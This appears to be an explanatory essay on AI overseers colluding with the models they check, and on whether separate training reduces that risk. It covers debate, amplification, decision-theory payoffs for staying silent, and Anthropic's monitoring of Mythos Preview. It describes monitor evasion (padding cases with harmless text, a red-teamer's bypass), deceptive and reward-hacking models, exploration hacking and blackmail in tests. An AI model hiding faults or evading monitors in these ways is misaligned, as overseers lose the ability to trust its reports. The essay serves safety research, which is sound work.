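# Collusion between an AI overseer and the AI it oversees, and whether separate training reduces the risk

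## Overseers, trained models and what collusion between them means

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges the outputs or internal workings of another AI, either alone or as an assistant to a human. The AI being judged is called the trained model because developers often use the overseer's verdicts to train it. The two collude when the overseer recognises that the trained model has behaved badly but reports the behaviour as acceptable. Developers have a practical reason to use a copy of the trained model, or a closely related model, as the overseer, because it is often the most capable checker available. Researchers have made proposals and run experiments to address whether a separately trained overseer would be less likely to collude.

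People hand checking to machines because they cannot do enough of it themselves. Tallinn and Ngo make this case in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, which describes an arrangement they call supervised delegation. A delegate is an AI that falls between a tool with a fixed interface and an autonomous agent with lasting goals of its own. It takes a request in ordinary language, makes whatever decisions the job requires, and has no goals beyond what people have asked of it. Keeping delegates trustworthy takes continuous monitoring, and Tallinn and Ngo look first to end users to supply the evaluations. They argue that even a great many human evaluations will fall short, because AIs will make decisions faster, and generate more data, than people can follow. There are also some outputs that people cannot judge however much time they have. Expert chess and Go players already struggle to tell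 an AI's blunder from a brilliant move, and the consequences of real-world decisions are much harder to trace than those of a move in a board game.

One response is to give the human better tools. Another is to delegate the supervision too, so that one AI supervises a second, which may supervise a third. Tallinn and Ngo call this recursive supervision and considered it speculative when they wrote, but simple versions are now routine. For example, coding agents write a change to a program and then review their own request to merge it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) takes this practice as its starting point. Some developers also hope to automate AI safety research, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the AI's solutions may rest on arguments that no human can evaluate.

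### Where the overseer enters

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in two broad stages. In the first, the network predicts the next word across a large amount of general text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct words slightly more probable. This produces a base model, from which a developer can make several specialised models. In the second stage, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models from one developer that share a design, data or a base model form a model family.

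An overseer can supply that score. People can't grade billions of attempts by hand, so a developer may train a reward model, a network that imitates human evaluations, to grade the attempts people don't. An overseer can instead work after training, when it reads the model's finished outputs or examines its internal activity and reports to the people who decide whether to use the model.

When an overseer's scores are used to train a model, the model can learn to provoke any mistake the overseer makes consistently. A single inspection after training does not create this risk, unless the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes.

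### Collusion, shared error and gaming

Suppose a company asks a trained model to write a login program. The program works, except that one kind of malformed username lets a visitor in without a password. An overseer reads the code and approves it.

The approval may result from a shared error, where both models are wrong about the same thing and neither intends it. For example, both may have learned from the same tutorials that a certain routine rejects malformed names when it doesn't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives a general reason to expect such errors, namely that shared weights, data and training processes may make the work of AIs more correlated than that of different people.

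The trained model may instead be gaming the overseer, exploiting an honest overseer's mistakes. Suppose that over thousands of scored attempts, the overseer gave high marks to code that passed the supplied tests and had reassuring comments. The trained model now writes that sort of code, and the fault is in a part the tests don't cover. Tallinn and Ngo describe a real case in which a human judge rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. Reward models can be gamed too. In another experiment, after humans stopped providing new evaluations, the agents eventually found undesirable behaviours that the reward model still scored highly.

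An overseer colludes if it follows the malformed username through the code, sees that it grants access, and approves the code anyway. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion by what the overseer recognises and what it then reports, and requires no signal between the two models. Older usage is narrower. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) traces the phrase "secret collusion" to work from 2023 and 2024 on agents that cooperate without their overseer's knowledge, for instance by hiding messages in normal-looking text. A search for hidden messages would miss an overseer that recognises a problem and doesn't report it.

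The three cases need different fixes. A more capable overseer helps against gaming, and an overseer with different knowledge helps against shared error, but a colluding overseer has already found the fault, so improving its ability to find faults doesn't help. The overseer gives the same verdict in all three cases, so telling them apart requires examining its reasoning or internal activity, which is also hard. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internals, on groups of AI agents. The published detectors could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that received the same instruction to collude and refused. The paper's own best probe scored 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1.00 is perfect, but dropped to 0.61 when it could no longer draw on the instruction.

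### Three routes to collusion

Collusion arises most simply from a shared goal. If training has given both models a goal their developers would not endorse, the overseer protects the trained model's behaviour because that behaviour serves the overseer's goal too. This is most worrying with a deceptive model, which behaves well when checked so that it can pursue other goals later. A copy of such a model acting as overseer would have the same reasons for concealment. It might approve the login program because the fault gives both of them a way into the company's systems. Khullar and colleagues describe the hypothesis similarly, suggesting that a misaligned model might decline to report an action as malicious once it infers that another copy of itself took the action.

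Models with different goals could still collude by exchanging favours. The overseer might approve today's program because the trained model will review the overseer's own code next week, or because it expects some other repayment. Unlike collusion based on a shared goal, this requires either further dealings or a believable promise, as well as some way to find out whether the other side kept its part. AIs that take turns reviewing one another have those further dealings. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* lists agents that review each other's work among the settings in which collusion has appeared without anyone asking for it, along with AI trading agents and agents in training against an overseer. The list does not show whether any of those agents expected repayment.

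The remaining route to collusion requires neither a common goal nor repayment. Two copies of one model, each concerned only with its own reward, may reach the same decision without communicating, and both may know this. Game theorists model this situation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let *b* be the probability that if one player switches its choice, the other does too. Starting from mutual defection, a player expects 2*b* points if it switches to cooperating and 1 if it keeps defecting, so cooperating is the better choice when *b* is greater than one half.

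That reasoning is controversial. A causal decision theorist objects that my choice doesn't *cause* my copy's choice, so I should defect regardless. An evidential decision theorist treats my choice as evidence about my copy's, and so recommends cooperation. Another version of the problem avoids this dispute by letting programs read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with opponents whose code is identical to its own, byte for byte. FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, so two FairBots provably cooperate without checking that they are copies. Nobody can run such proofs on today's language models, but the example shows that small differences between two programs need not stop them from coordinating.

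In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on this game. In the plain one-shot version, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated fully at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to self-interest, and as the stated similarity rose, they increasingly argued that similar players would choose alike. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at 70% cooperation and fell back to zero as similarity approached 100%, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

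The models played these games for points, with ten samples per decision, and none had to cover up a fault, so applying the results to oversight is an inference. Kundu and colleagues make that inference, warning that similar agents may collude against users. They also measured the actual similarity of five models from four developers on tests of values and reasoning. The scores ran from 62% to 99%, except for simple agreement on very hard exam questions, which was lower. Most of the models cooperated in roughly that range. Some also cooperated based on similarity scores that reflected only random noise. An overseer from a different developer may therefore still be similar enough to collude with the model it oversees, or may judge that it is even when it isn't.

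### Kinds of separation

Separation is any difference that a developer puts between overseer and trained model. Roughly from the least to the most, the options are these:

- A fresh conversation. The same weights do both jobs, but the overseer sees the output as a new document, without the exchange that produced it.
- A different reward. The overseer earns its score for something else, such as finding faults, even if it is a copy of the trained model.
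- Different weights. Two models start from one base model and go through different further training, so that their numbers diverge while most of what they learned from general text stays common to both.
- A different base model, which a developer trains from its own starting point.
- Different data, so that the two networks also learn from different text or different examples.
- A different developer, with its own design choices, staff and methods of training.

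The order is approximate because two base models can learn from the same text, and two developers may buy the same data or train on each other's outputs.

Even the easiest item on the list, a fresh conversation, has a measurable effect. Khullar and colleagues asked ten models to rate code and other actions, sometimes directly after producing them and sometimes in a new conversation where a user presented the same material. Models were more lenient in the original conversation. Their ratings separated working from broken code almost perfectly in a fresh conversation (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), but this fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. In one setting, a model became five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference; the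 leniency depended on the code appearing in the model's own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues doubt that this leniency has the same causes as deliberate collusion. A fresh conversation can't be expected to prevent deliberate collusion, because a copy with a shared goal keeps that goal in every conversation.

### The informed oversight problem

The considerations so far all favour distance between the overseer and the trained model. The main consideration against distance comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who called it the informed oversight problem. To reward the right behaviour, an overseer needs to know what the trained model knows about its own output. For example, a model asked to write an original story might copy a passage from an obscure book. An overseer unfamiliar with the book would give the story full marks, even if that overseer were more intelligent than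 the model.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more formal version, in which a strong agent B, with preferences described by a utility function *U*, oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output *y*, and B gives it the reward *B*(*y*). If *B*(*y*) is an efficient estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict the estimate's errors, then from A's point of view maximising the reward is the same as maximising *U*. If A knows something about *y* that B does not, the estimate has errors that A can predict, and the reward may favour an output that B would reject if it knew more. In the login example, the trained model might have learned from an old bug report that the routine lets malformed names through, while an overseer trained on other data does not know this.

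A copy of the trained model has read the same bug report, and it may also be better placed to interpret the trained model's internal activity. Some evidence supports this. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe in words what patterns inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, respond to. They scored each description by how well it predicted the real activity. On ordinary internal states, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when explaining itself, and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 49.3. Qwen3-8B, from another developer, scored 21.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6, which rose to 33.8 when the researchers first fitted a translation between the two networks' internal activity. Resemblance to the model being explained therefore mattered more than capability, and the near-tie between the two small Llamas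 suggests that an overseer with different weights can explain the trained model almost as well as a copy can.

The evidence is more mixed for predicting behaviour. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen3-8B's answers would change when a hint was removed from the question. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 83.4% of the time, and Llama's 58.1%. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used nearly the same pair of models, trained each on claims about its own behaviour and about the other's, and found that the outside model did just as well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than explanations from stronger models of other families. Those outside models had not been trained on the model they were explaining, however, which may account for part of the gap. *Understanding AI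 from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that explainers built from the target model itself usually work better than explainers built from another. It also cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, the setting for how random their output is, no better than they predict other models'. Similarity to the target model looks like a fairly solid advantage for reading its internals, at least in small models, but the evidence that it helps in predicting behaviour is unsettled.

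## Using a model to check itself

If closely related models are best at interpreting a model's internals, the model itself is a natural choice of overseer, with a human asking the questions. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) examines several versions of this arrangement, which differ mainly in what the developer does with the overseer's verdict.

### Amplification and inspection

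Hubinger writes Amp(M), short for "amplification", for a procedure in which a human answers a question with help from a model M. If the question is whether the login program is secure, the human might ask M what each routine does and which usernames it rejects, then combine the replies into a better answer than either could have given alone. The developer trains M to produce that answer without the human. The human then consults the improved M, which makes Amp(M) better too, and the cycle repeats. If M imitated Amp(M) perfectly in every round, it would end up behaving like an enormous tree of humans consulting other humans, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The scheme is appealing because all the judgement in such a tree comes from people, whom the developer can choose and instruct.

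Training may not produce such an imitator. M might pick up some other goal and imitate well only to avoid correction. Hubinger therefore has a human inspect the new M, with help from a previous version, each time the developer updates the version that supplies the answers to imitate. They look for deception and other catastrophic behaviour using transparency tools, which read a network's internals, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. Hubinger notes that M can also stand in for the human part of the time, for example on questions where it is confident, so the human may do less of the overseeing.

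Hubinger had a reason to expect the earlier version to be strong enough to inspect M. M learns by imitating a human who consults a fixed earlier version of M, and the same combination does the inspecting, so the overseer is at least as capable as anything M was trained to imitate. But M could still become more capable than the overseer, because to be practical to run, it has to compress the behavior it imitates into a form that takes less compute.

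Even an overseer stronger than M might fail, because hiding deception could be easier than finding it. Hubinger thought which was easier would depend heavily on the quality of the transparency tools. The inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch the first signs of deception, because a model that has become deceptive may start to disguise its internal workings.

### Training on the verdict

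The developer can instead feed the overseer's verdict into M's training. M then learns from two signals at once, one for how closely its answers match those of Amp(M), and one for how likely Amp(M) thinks M is to cause a catastrophe. This is called relaxed adversarial training, and Hubinger's earlier post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains how to compute the second signal. Amp(M) first describes a situation, α, in which M might behave unacceptably. It doesn't have to construct the situation, which is the "relaxed" part. This matters because a deceptive model might wait for something that nobody can yet produce, such as the factors of a particular 2048-bit number. Amp(M) then estimates two probabilities, and M's penalty is their product:

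penalty = P(α arises in use) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given α)

For example, if Amp(M) estimates that one login in a hundred will have a malformed username and that M will let in half of those visitors, the penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Amp(M) makes both estimates and also chooses α. A copy of M that acted to protect M could therefore choose a harmless situation, or give a low estimate for a dangerous one.

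Periodic inspection and training on the overseer's verdict fail in different ways. Between inspections, M has time to become deceptive, and the overseer must then find something that M is trying to hide. Training M with a constant penalty might steer it away from deception before it begins, but could also teach it to disguise a fault instead of removing it. Hubinger hoped this would be an ordinary overfitting problem, since at that stage M is not yet trying to fool the overseer, and training just happens to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

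Hubinger also considered replacing imitation with approval, so that M's reward is how much Amp(M) approves of its answer. People generally find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, so approval could give M a richer training signal than imitation. But it also gives M a direct incentive to fool the human in the overseer, and Hubinger warned that this might make M more prone to hide facts during an inspection. This version is the closest of the three to what developers now do.

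### The cascade objection

In all three versions, M is part of its own overseer. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* separates two problems here. The oversight problem is whether an honest Amp(M) could correct a bad M. The recursion problem, which includes collusion, is how to keep Amp(M) honest when M isn't.

The post proposes relying on an old version of M that people already trust. Suppose this version can reliably inspect its successors for a certain number of training steps before they become able to deceive it. Just before that limit, the developer uses it to search the versions produced since, halving the range each time, for the first one that behaves unacceptably. The developer then retrains from the version before that one in a way that removes the fault. The process only has to handle the models that training actually passes through, not an arbitrarily bad model.

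A reader of the 2020 overview described how using a model's previous version to check it could go wrong. The model realises that its goals differ from those of the humans and decides to hide this. The human then asks the previous version to examine the model. Because the two versions reason alike, the previous version realises the same thing about itself during the examination and makes the same decision, so the overseer becomes deceptive just when the human is relying on it.

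Hubinger agreed that this was a problem and replied that a model which *will* turn deceptive once it has thought enough is already unsafe, and that the previous version must be able to recognise this before either of them has done the thinking. Hubinger granted that this could be quite difficult, and suggested checking for an easier property, myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what HCH would answer, without considering the answer's consequences. As Hubinger had argued in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), deception benefits a model only if it can cooperate now and gain from defecting later. A myopic model doesn't consider later gains, so it has no reason to deceive. It also has no reason to cover for another model, either to advance a shared plan or in return for a favour.

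The reply works if the check is reliable. Suppose people can establish without help that the first version is myopic, perhaps because it is too simple not to be. The first version then has no motive to lie about the second, nor the second about the third, so the cascade never starts. But a single mistake can defeat the scheme, because a version wrongly judged myopic may approve successors that share its goal. If each round carried a 2% risk of such a mistake, the chance of getting through fifty rounds without one would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

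It's also unclear how to perform the check. When another reader asked whether an algorithm could verify myopia or whether that would require human judgement, Hubinger replied that nobody knew yet. In the comments on the 2019 post, he conceded that without a reliable check, a competitive model might be only "deceptively myopic", meaning that it only appears indifferent to the future. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected there that even a short horizon may be too long, because a system that cares only about the next second would use up all the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped in the remaining half.

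Hubinger's best argument for myopia was that it has no downside in this scheme. A model that cared about later rounds might return blank answers, since a human who gets no help is easier to predict, whereas a myopic model would try to match the human. That argument doesn't carry over to current systems, which developers reward for completing long tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists rewards for long-range planning among the things that could, in theory, teach a model to seek power. An overseer could be myopic when the agent it watches is not, because judging a piece of work can mean answering a single question. But the overseer would then need different training from the agent, and an earlier version of the agent was trained the same way as the agent.

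### Before there is anything to oversee

The chain also needs a starting point. Ideally, oversight would begin with the first step of training, so that M never has a chance to go wrong unobserved. But a new network's weights are random, so it has no goals or algorithms for a transparency tool to find, and it outputs gibberish in response to every adversarial attack. It also can't help a human oversee anything, because it can't write a sentence or judge what people would find acceptable.

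Some training must therefore come before any oversight, most likely the stage in which the model learns to predict general text. The developer has to hope that this stage doesn't produce a model capable of deception. An older, finished model could serve as the overseer, but before this stage the new network would still contain nothing to inspect. Anthropic believes that Claude models' willingness to blackmail people in some tests came from this first stage, and that later training didn't suppress it enough. Willingness to blackmail is not a hidden plan, though, so it doesn't show that training on general text can produce a model that would deceive its first overseer.

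### From Constitutional AI to current practice

Developers adopted self-checking before anyone had solved these problems, and for a more modest purpose. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to refuse harmful requests with much less human labelling. In the first stage, the researchers gave a model harmful requests, then asked it to criticise its own answers using a written principle and rewrite them. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers, and a language model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices, in place of human judgements about harm, to train a reward model, whose scores then trained the final model. People still wrote the principles and judged which answers were most helpful.

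The second stage resembles Hubinger's approval version, except that no human takes part in the individual judgements. The model has the same incentive to produce whatever the overseer approves of. This is tolerable for harmful answers, because people can read a sample of them and see whether the method worked. It is more of a problem if the model wants to conceal a goal, because the method doesn't examine the model's internals and the model has no reason to expose that goal when criticising its own answers.

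Since then, AI overseers have spread from training into safety testing. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it extensively used Claude models to grade, monitor and score Claude Opus 4.6, both in training and in evaluation. It acknowledges the risk that the scorers might systematically cooperate with Opus 4.6 to hide evidence of coherent misalignment, meaning consistently pursued bad goals. Anthropic judged this unlikely and gave three kinds of evidence.

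Human reading is the best of the three. Researchers spent tens of hours going through transcripts from the most important settings. They found few important cases that the scorers had missed, and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. They picked a "substantial minority" of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches, or other methods that didn't depend on a model's score. For the rest, a colluding scorer could have influenced which transcripts people saw. Researchers also looked at only a small handful of the model-graded transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden side task unnoticed.

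Anthropic also tried to provoke collusion directly. It made Claude Opus 4.6 the monitor in scenarios where a misaligned model might overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself, and observed nothing concerning. The samples were small, and Claude Opus 4.5, a slightly older model, graded most of them. If Claude models share a tendency to cover for one another, Opus 4.5 would be a poor judge of it. The remaining evidence, which Anthropic calls less direct, is a test in which Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference for its own outputs when grading.

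Anthropic also wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which includes a section on the limited opportunity for collusion. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence from public use came from outside the chain of Claude models, but it was available only after release.

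### An older model watches a newer one

In April 2026, Anthropic repeated most of this argument for Claude Mythos Preview, almost word for word. Opus 4.6 now graded the scenarios in which Mythos Preview might protect a copy of itself. This time Anthropic acknowledged that a model had written those scenarios and that they were probably not very realistic.

Opus 4.6 also became the main monitor of how Anthropic's own staff use Mythos Preview. One monitor reads what Mythos Preview writes, including its reasoning, for most internal users. A second reads a sample of the users' requests as well. Further filters discard most of the flags, and researchers review about 50 of the remaining records by hand each week.

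This is close to Hubinger's suggestion of relying on an old, trusted version, but the capability argument no longer supports it. Hubinger expected the overseer to be at least as strong as the trained model's targets, but Anthropic says the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between its previous releases. The two models are also more closely related than one would guess from their separate names. According to Anthropic, the early training of Opus 4.6 included transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from models before them.

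Anthropic tested the monitor on 69 cases in which Mythos Preview had succeeded at a hidden side task. Opus 4.6 flagged 70% of them when it had to answer at once and 93% when it could reason first. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around the system, and the best attack strategy got past the monitor almost every time. On a set of difficult cases, the reasoning monitor detected 87%, but only 32% when the testers placed each case between two long stretches of harmless text.

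Most of these results concern an overseer's ability to find faults. Losing track of a fault in a very long record is an honest mistake, not collusion. The 93% figure is evidence against the idea that Opus 4.6 is lenient towards anything a related model does. It is weaker evidence about collusion over a shared goal, because the testers had set Mythos Preview's side tasks and Opus 4.6 had nothing to gain from hiding them.

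The more relevant evidence is that Anthropic read some of the monitors' written reasoning and concluded that they do report what they notice. Written reasoning is the right place to look for collusion, but two months earlier Anthropic had written that it had little confidence in any frontier model to give a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. For Opus 4.6, it claimed only that complicated step-by-step reasoning would show up in the text. Deciding to leave one fault out of a report may not take many steps, so it might not show up there.

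Anthropic also tested its audit, which relies partly on Claude models, on a model it had trained to misbehave. This model inserted bugs into code, but only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed the behaviour because it never created those conditions, a failure that did not require any overseer to collude. Monitoring of everyday use caught the behaviour, and Anthropic's tools for checking training data flagged the data that had produced it.

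Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for its earlier models. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

### Evidence that fails together

Checking a model with related models is risky even if no overseer colludes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026, considers a chain much like Hubinger's. Each generation of AI agents does the research meant to show that the next generation isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper argues that even if the agents don't sabotage this research, the chain could fail because people might combine the agents' results as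 if they were independent when they aren't.

The paper's example is ten research papers by one agent, each with evidence that its successor is safe. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten papers fail when it is, then the chance that they are all wrong is at least one in ten. (The probabilities here are only illustrative.)

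The paper acknowledges that human researchers share assumptions and biases too, but claims that the weights, data and training AI agents share add further correlations. For example, agents that learned from the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. Some correlations are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are hard to find because a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. The size of the effect is unknown, since the paper doesn't measure it, but it seems hard to dispute that research is more correlated when the researchers are copies of one network.

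The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's case against collusion. Opus 4.6 graded most of the scenarios in which Mythos Preview might have protected its own copy, and it also monitors Mythos Preview in everyday use. If Opus 4.6 tended to excuse its successor, both results would look better than they should. Only the evidence from transcripts that people chose and read without a model's help would be unaffected.

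## Giving copies of one model opposing or separate rewards

A developer who has to use a copy of the trained model as its overseer can still reward the copy for something different. The best-known way to do this is debate, described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AIs see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

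Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali won't work because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport, because each debater had a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's case. Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth, since its opponent would expose a lie.

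In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions far beyond its own ability. One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers below some enormous number. Alice states a total for the whole range and another for the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test. More generally, Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the judge never counts the primes, so the result depends on Bob. If he deliberately points to a half that Alice counted correctly, the debate ends in a true statement and her false total stands.

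The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The researchers assigned the roles, and neither debater could gain anything outside the game, so the experiment couldn't have revealed collusion.

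Irving and colleagues suggest giving both debaters the same weights, because a stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one couldn't refute. A copy is also likely to know what its opponent knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) presents debate as a way to bring out that knowledge. If an AI gives an answer that doesn't reflect the best of its knowledge, its copy can point this out and win the debate. Google DeepMind, whose safety plans the paper describes, intended to work on debate more than on any other method of helping human judges.

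Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but thought this would be less safe. Nobody can define honesty well enough in advance, so the two could collect the reward by telling lies that agreed with each other.

### When silence pays

Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of one model, and each has written a login program for the same company. Both programs let in any visitor who types a certain malformed username, and both copies know it. A copy that exposes the fault in its opponent's program, while its own goes unmentioned, wins the debate. Winning pays 1 and losing pays −1. If both copies expose the fault, or neither does, the judge decides on other grounds and each copy averages 0. But if neither does, the company installs a program with a way in, which the copies may later be able to use. Let *p* be the chance that this joint scheme succeeds, and *v*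 its value to each copy, in the same units as a win. A copy can then expect these payoffs:

| | The other copy exposes the fault | The other copy stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Expose the fault | 0 | 1 |
| Stay silent | −1 | *pv* |

If a copy chooses independently and is sure that its opponent will stay silent, it stays silent only if *pv* is greater than 1. If the scheme has a 2% chance of success and is worth 100 wins, *pv* is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so silence is better. If the chance is 0.5%, *pv* is 0.5, so the copy should expose the fault. Doubt about the opponent raises the threshold. If the copy thinks its opponent is only 50% likely to stay silent, *pv* has to exceed 2.

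Copies that expect to choose alike expect an average of 0 each if both expose the fault and *pv* each if both stay silent. Any positive *pv* now favours silence, so the 0.5% chance is enough. The rules still offer a reward for exposing the fault, but neither copy expects to collect it, because each expects that if it exposes the fault, the other will too.

Real copies fall in between, since they see different prompts and choose their words partly at random. Let *b* again be the probability that if one copy switches its choice, the other does too. If both copies start out silent, one that switches to exposing the fault gets 1 with probability 1 − *b* and an average of 0 otherwise. Silence is therefore better when *pv* is greater than 1 − *b*, so if *b* is 0.9, *pv* only has to exceed 0.1. A causal decision theorist would keep the threshold at 1, but most of the language models that Kundu and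 colleagues tested cooperated with a player they believed to be identical.

All of this assumes that the copies have goals beyond the game. For a myopic copy, *v* is zero, so silence is never the better choice. Trading wins over many debates doesn't help the copies either. Irving and colleagues point out that when every game is zero-sum, debaters who remember earlier games do no better than those who treat each game as separate.

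The paper does consider a reward from outside the game. A strong enough Alice might hack the software that runs the debate, so that the game stops being zero-sum and both debaters win forever. Irving and colleagues reply that Bob could win by pointing out what Alice is doing. He could, but he would be giving up a permanent win for a single one. Irving and colleagues admit some unease, because the debaters might stay honest throughout training, and then nobody would learn whether debate could correct a sudden large defection.

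### Davidad's objection and the replies to it

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, thinks that in an unconstrained two-player game such as debate, the probability of collusion probably approaches 1 as the AIs become superintelligent. He also thinks that careful design and a large group of systems could make collusion very unlikely. In the silence calculation, more capable copies might be more likely to collude because they would be better at carrying out a joint scheme, which raises *p*, and perhaps better at predicting each other, which raises *b*.

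The objection applies to unconstrained games, so defenders of debate can look for constraints. Davidad prefers search algorithms in which an AI's guesses affect how fast the program finds an answer but not whether the answer is correct. That leaves the AI little room to coordinate with anyone. But these algorithms only work on problems where a program can guarantee correctness, and debate is meant for questions that need human judgement.

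One way to constrain the debaters is to let them examine each other's thinking. In Hubinger's version of debate, Alice can question earlier copies of Bob and use transparency tools on them, then show the judge any evidence of bad intentions. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's past internal activity, and expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. But in the login example, both copies already know about the fault. Better tools would help an honest debater prove its case to the judge, but a copy that prefers to stay silent has no reason to use them.

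Training may be a better defence, because it doesn't depend on predicting what a copy will do. If only one copy happens to expose the fault in some of the many training debates, that copy scores 1, and training makes exposing faults more likely. But if the copies always stay silent, there is no such behaviour to reinforce.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat this as one of the main gaps in the case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs, written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. To show that the agent is safe, the developer must defend four claims:

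- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well are honest in all but a small fraction of cases.
- The agent stays that honest in use, because the developer goes on training it.
- The remaining errors are too few to add up to a disaster.

The first claim fails if the debaters avoid trying some well-rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Two copies that never expose each other would be doing this. One proposed test keeps Alice fixed and trains Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back a better strategy. But Bob starts the test with the same weights and may keep holding back too. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that debaters have explored properly.

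For the fourth claim, the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours. It sends out something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the datacentre. This lowers *p* in the silence calculation. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, it averages one bad action per run, so sabotage that needs ten is unlikely to succeed in any single run. If the runs could coordinate, their bad actions would accumulate. A reset stops one run from leaving messages for the next, but Buhl and colleagues warn that the runs might coordinate without messages because they share an underlying system. The same similarity makes silence attractive to the two debaters.

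The judge may also be a model, trained to imitate human verdicts. Buhl and colleagues worry that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps colluding with the system in training. They would try to rule this out by testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but they don't know whether the argument would work for a highly capable judge. They conclude that the overall case isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is more critical of the whole approach, objecting that alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system, whereas in established safety engineering the case guides how people reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

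### When a debater can't find the fault

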